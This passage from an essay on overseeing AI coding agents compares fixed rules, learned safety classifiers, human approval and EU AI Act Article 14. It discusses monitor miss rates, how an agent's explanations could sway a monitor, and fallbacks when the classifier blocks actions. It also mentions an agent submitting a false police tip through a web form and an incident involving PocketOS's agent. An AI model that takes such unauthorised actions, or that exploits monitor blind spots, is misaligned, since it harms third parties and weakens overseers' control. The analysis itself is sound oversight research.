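Fixed rules may not need context if they cost little enough to apply every time. Railway, for example, can delay every deletion without determining which ones are mistakes. Suppose keeping a deleted database for two more days costs $1 and losing one by mistake costs $50,000. Delaying every deletion is then worthwhile if more than one in 50,000 is a mistake that someone would notice in time. For stored data, this argument seems right, and a fixed delay is probably a better last defence than a classifier that misses one dangerous action in six.

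It is less convincing for actions that affect other people. Before the false police tip, Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A fixed ban on submitting forms would have stopped the tip, but it would also have stopped the agent from booking a table or reporting a broken street light. Someone would have had to think of the ban beforehand, and the next harmful action might not involve a form.

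A learned monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent it watches, especially if one company trained both. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent's own explanations cannot persuade it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 per cent across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic had never seen. This gives some reassurance about deliberate attacks, but the results are little guide to how often the monitor and the agent would misread the same vague request. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* reports that OpenAI's Codex also passes some approvals to a separate reviewing agent, so this question applies to more than one company's product.

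Learned monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models, though the amount varies widely. A fixed permission takes almost no computing to enforce once someone has set it up.

Others may prefer to improve human review. The best evidence for this approach is that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a command. People seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. However, users may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, and a sound plan can still include a bad command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

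Auto mode also relies on people as its backup. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user to approve actions. At the measured rate of false alarms, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, or 42 minutes at two a second. This backup is the kind of manual approval that caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and it is not verified as an aircraft's recovery manoeuvre is. A user who has just been interrupted may be more alert than the study's testers, but the study did not test this.

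### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
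- interpret its output correctly, and ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants and assessing people's credit, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary coding agent is in neither group, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to PocketOS's agent even if it had been in force.

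The article sets no time limit for any of these actions, and people who have the power to intervene will not necessarily use it well. Anthropic's testers could have blocked every dangerous command they saw, but they approved 86 per cent of them. The article acknowledges this problem by mentioning automation bias, but people who know about the bias may still not overcome it after 50 harmless requests.

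When an agent acts fast, being able to reverse its output may matter more than being able to stop it. An agent that sorted two job applications a second would finish 600 in five minutes, probably before anyone had reason to stop it. A recruiter who found a fault the next day could still reconsider the rejected applicants if the employer had kept their applications and not yet filled the job.
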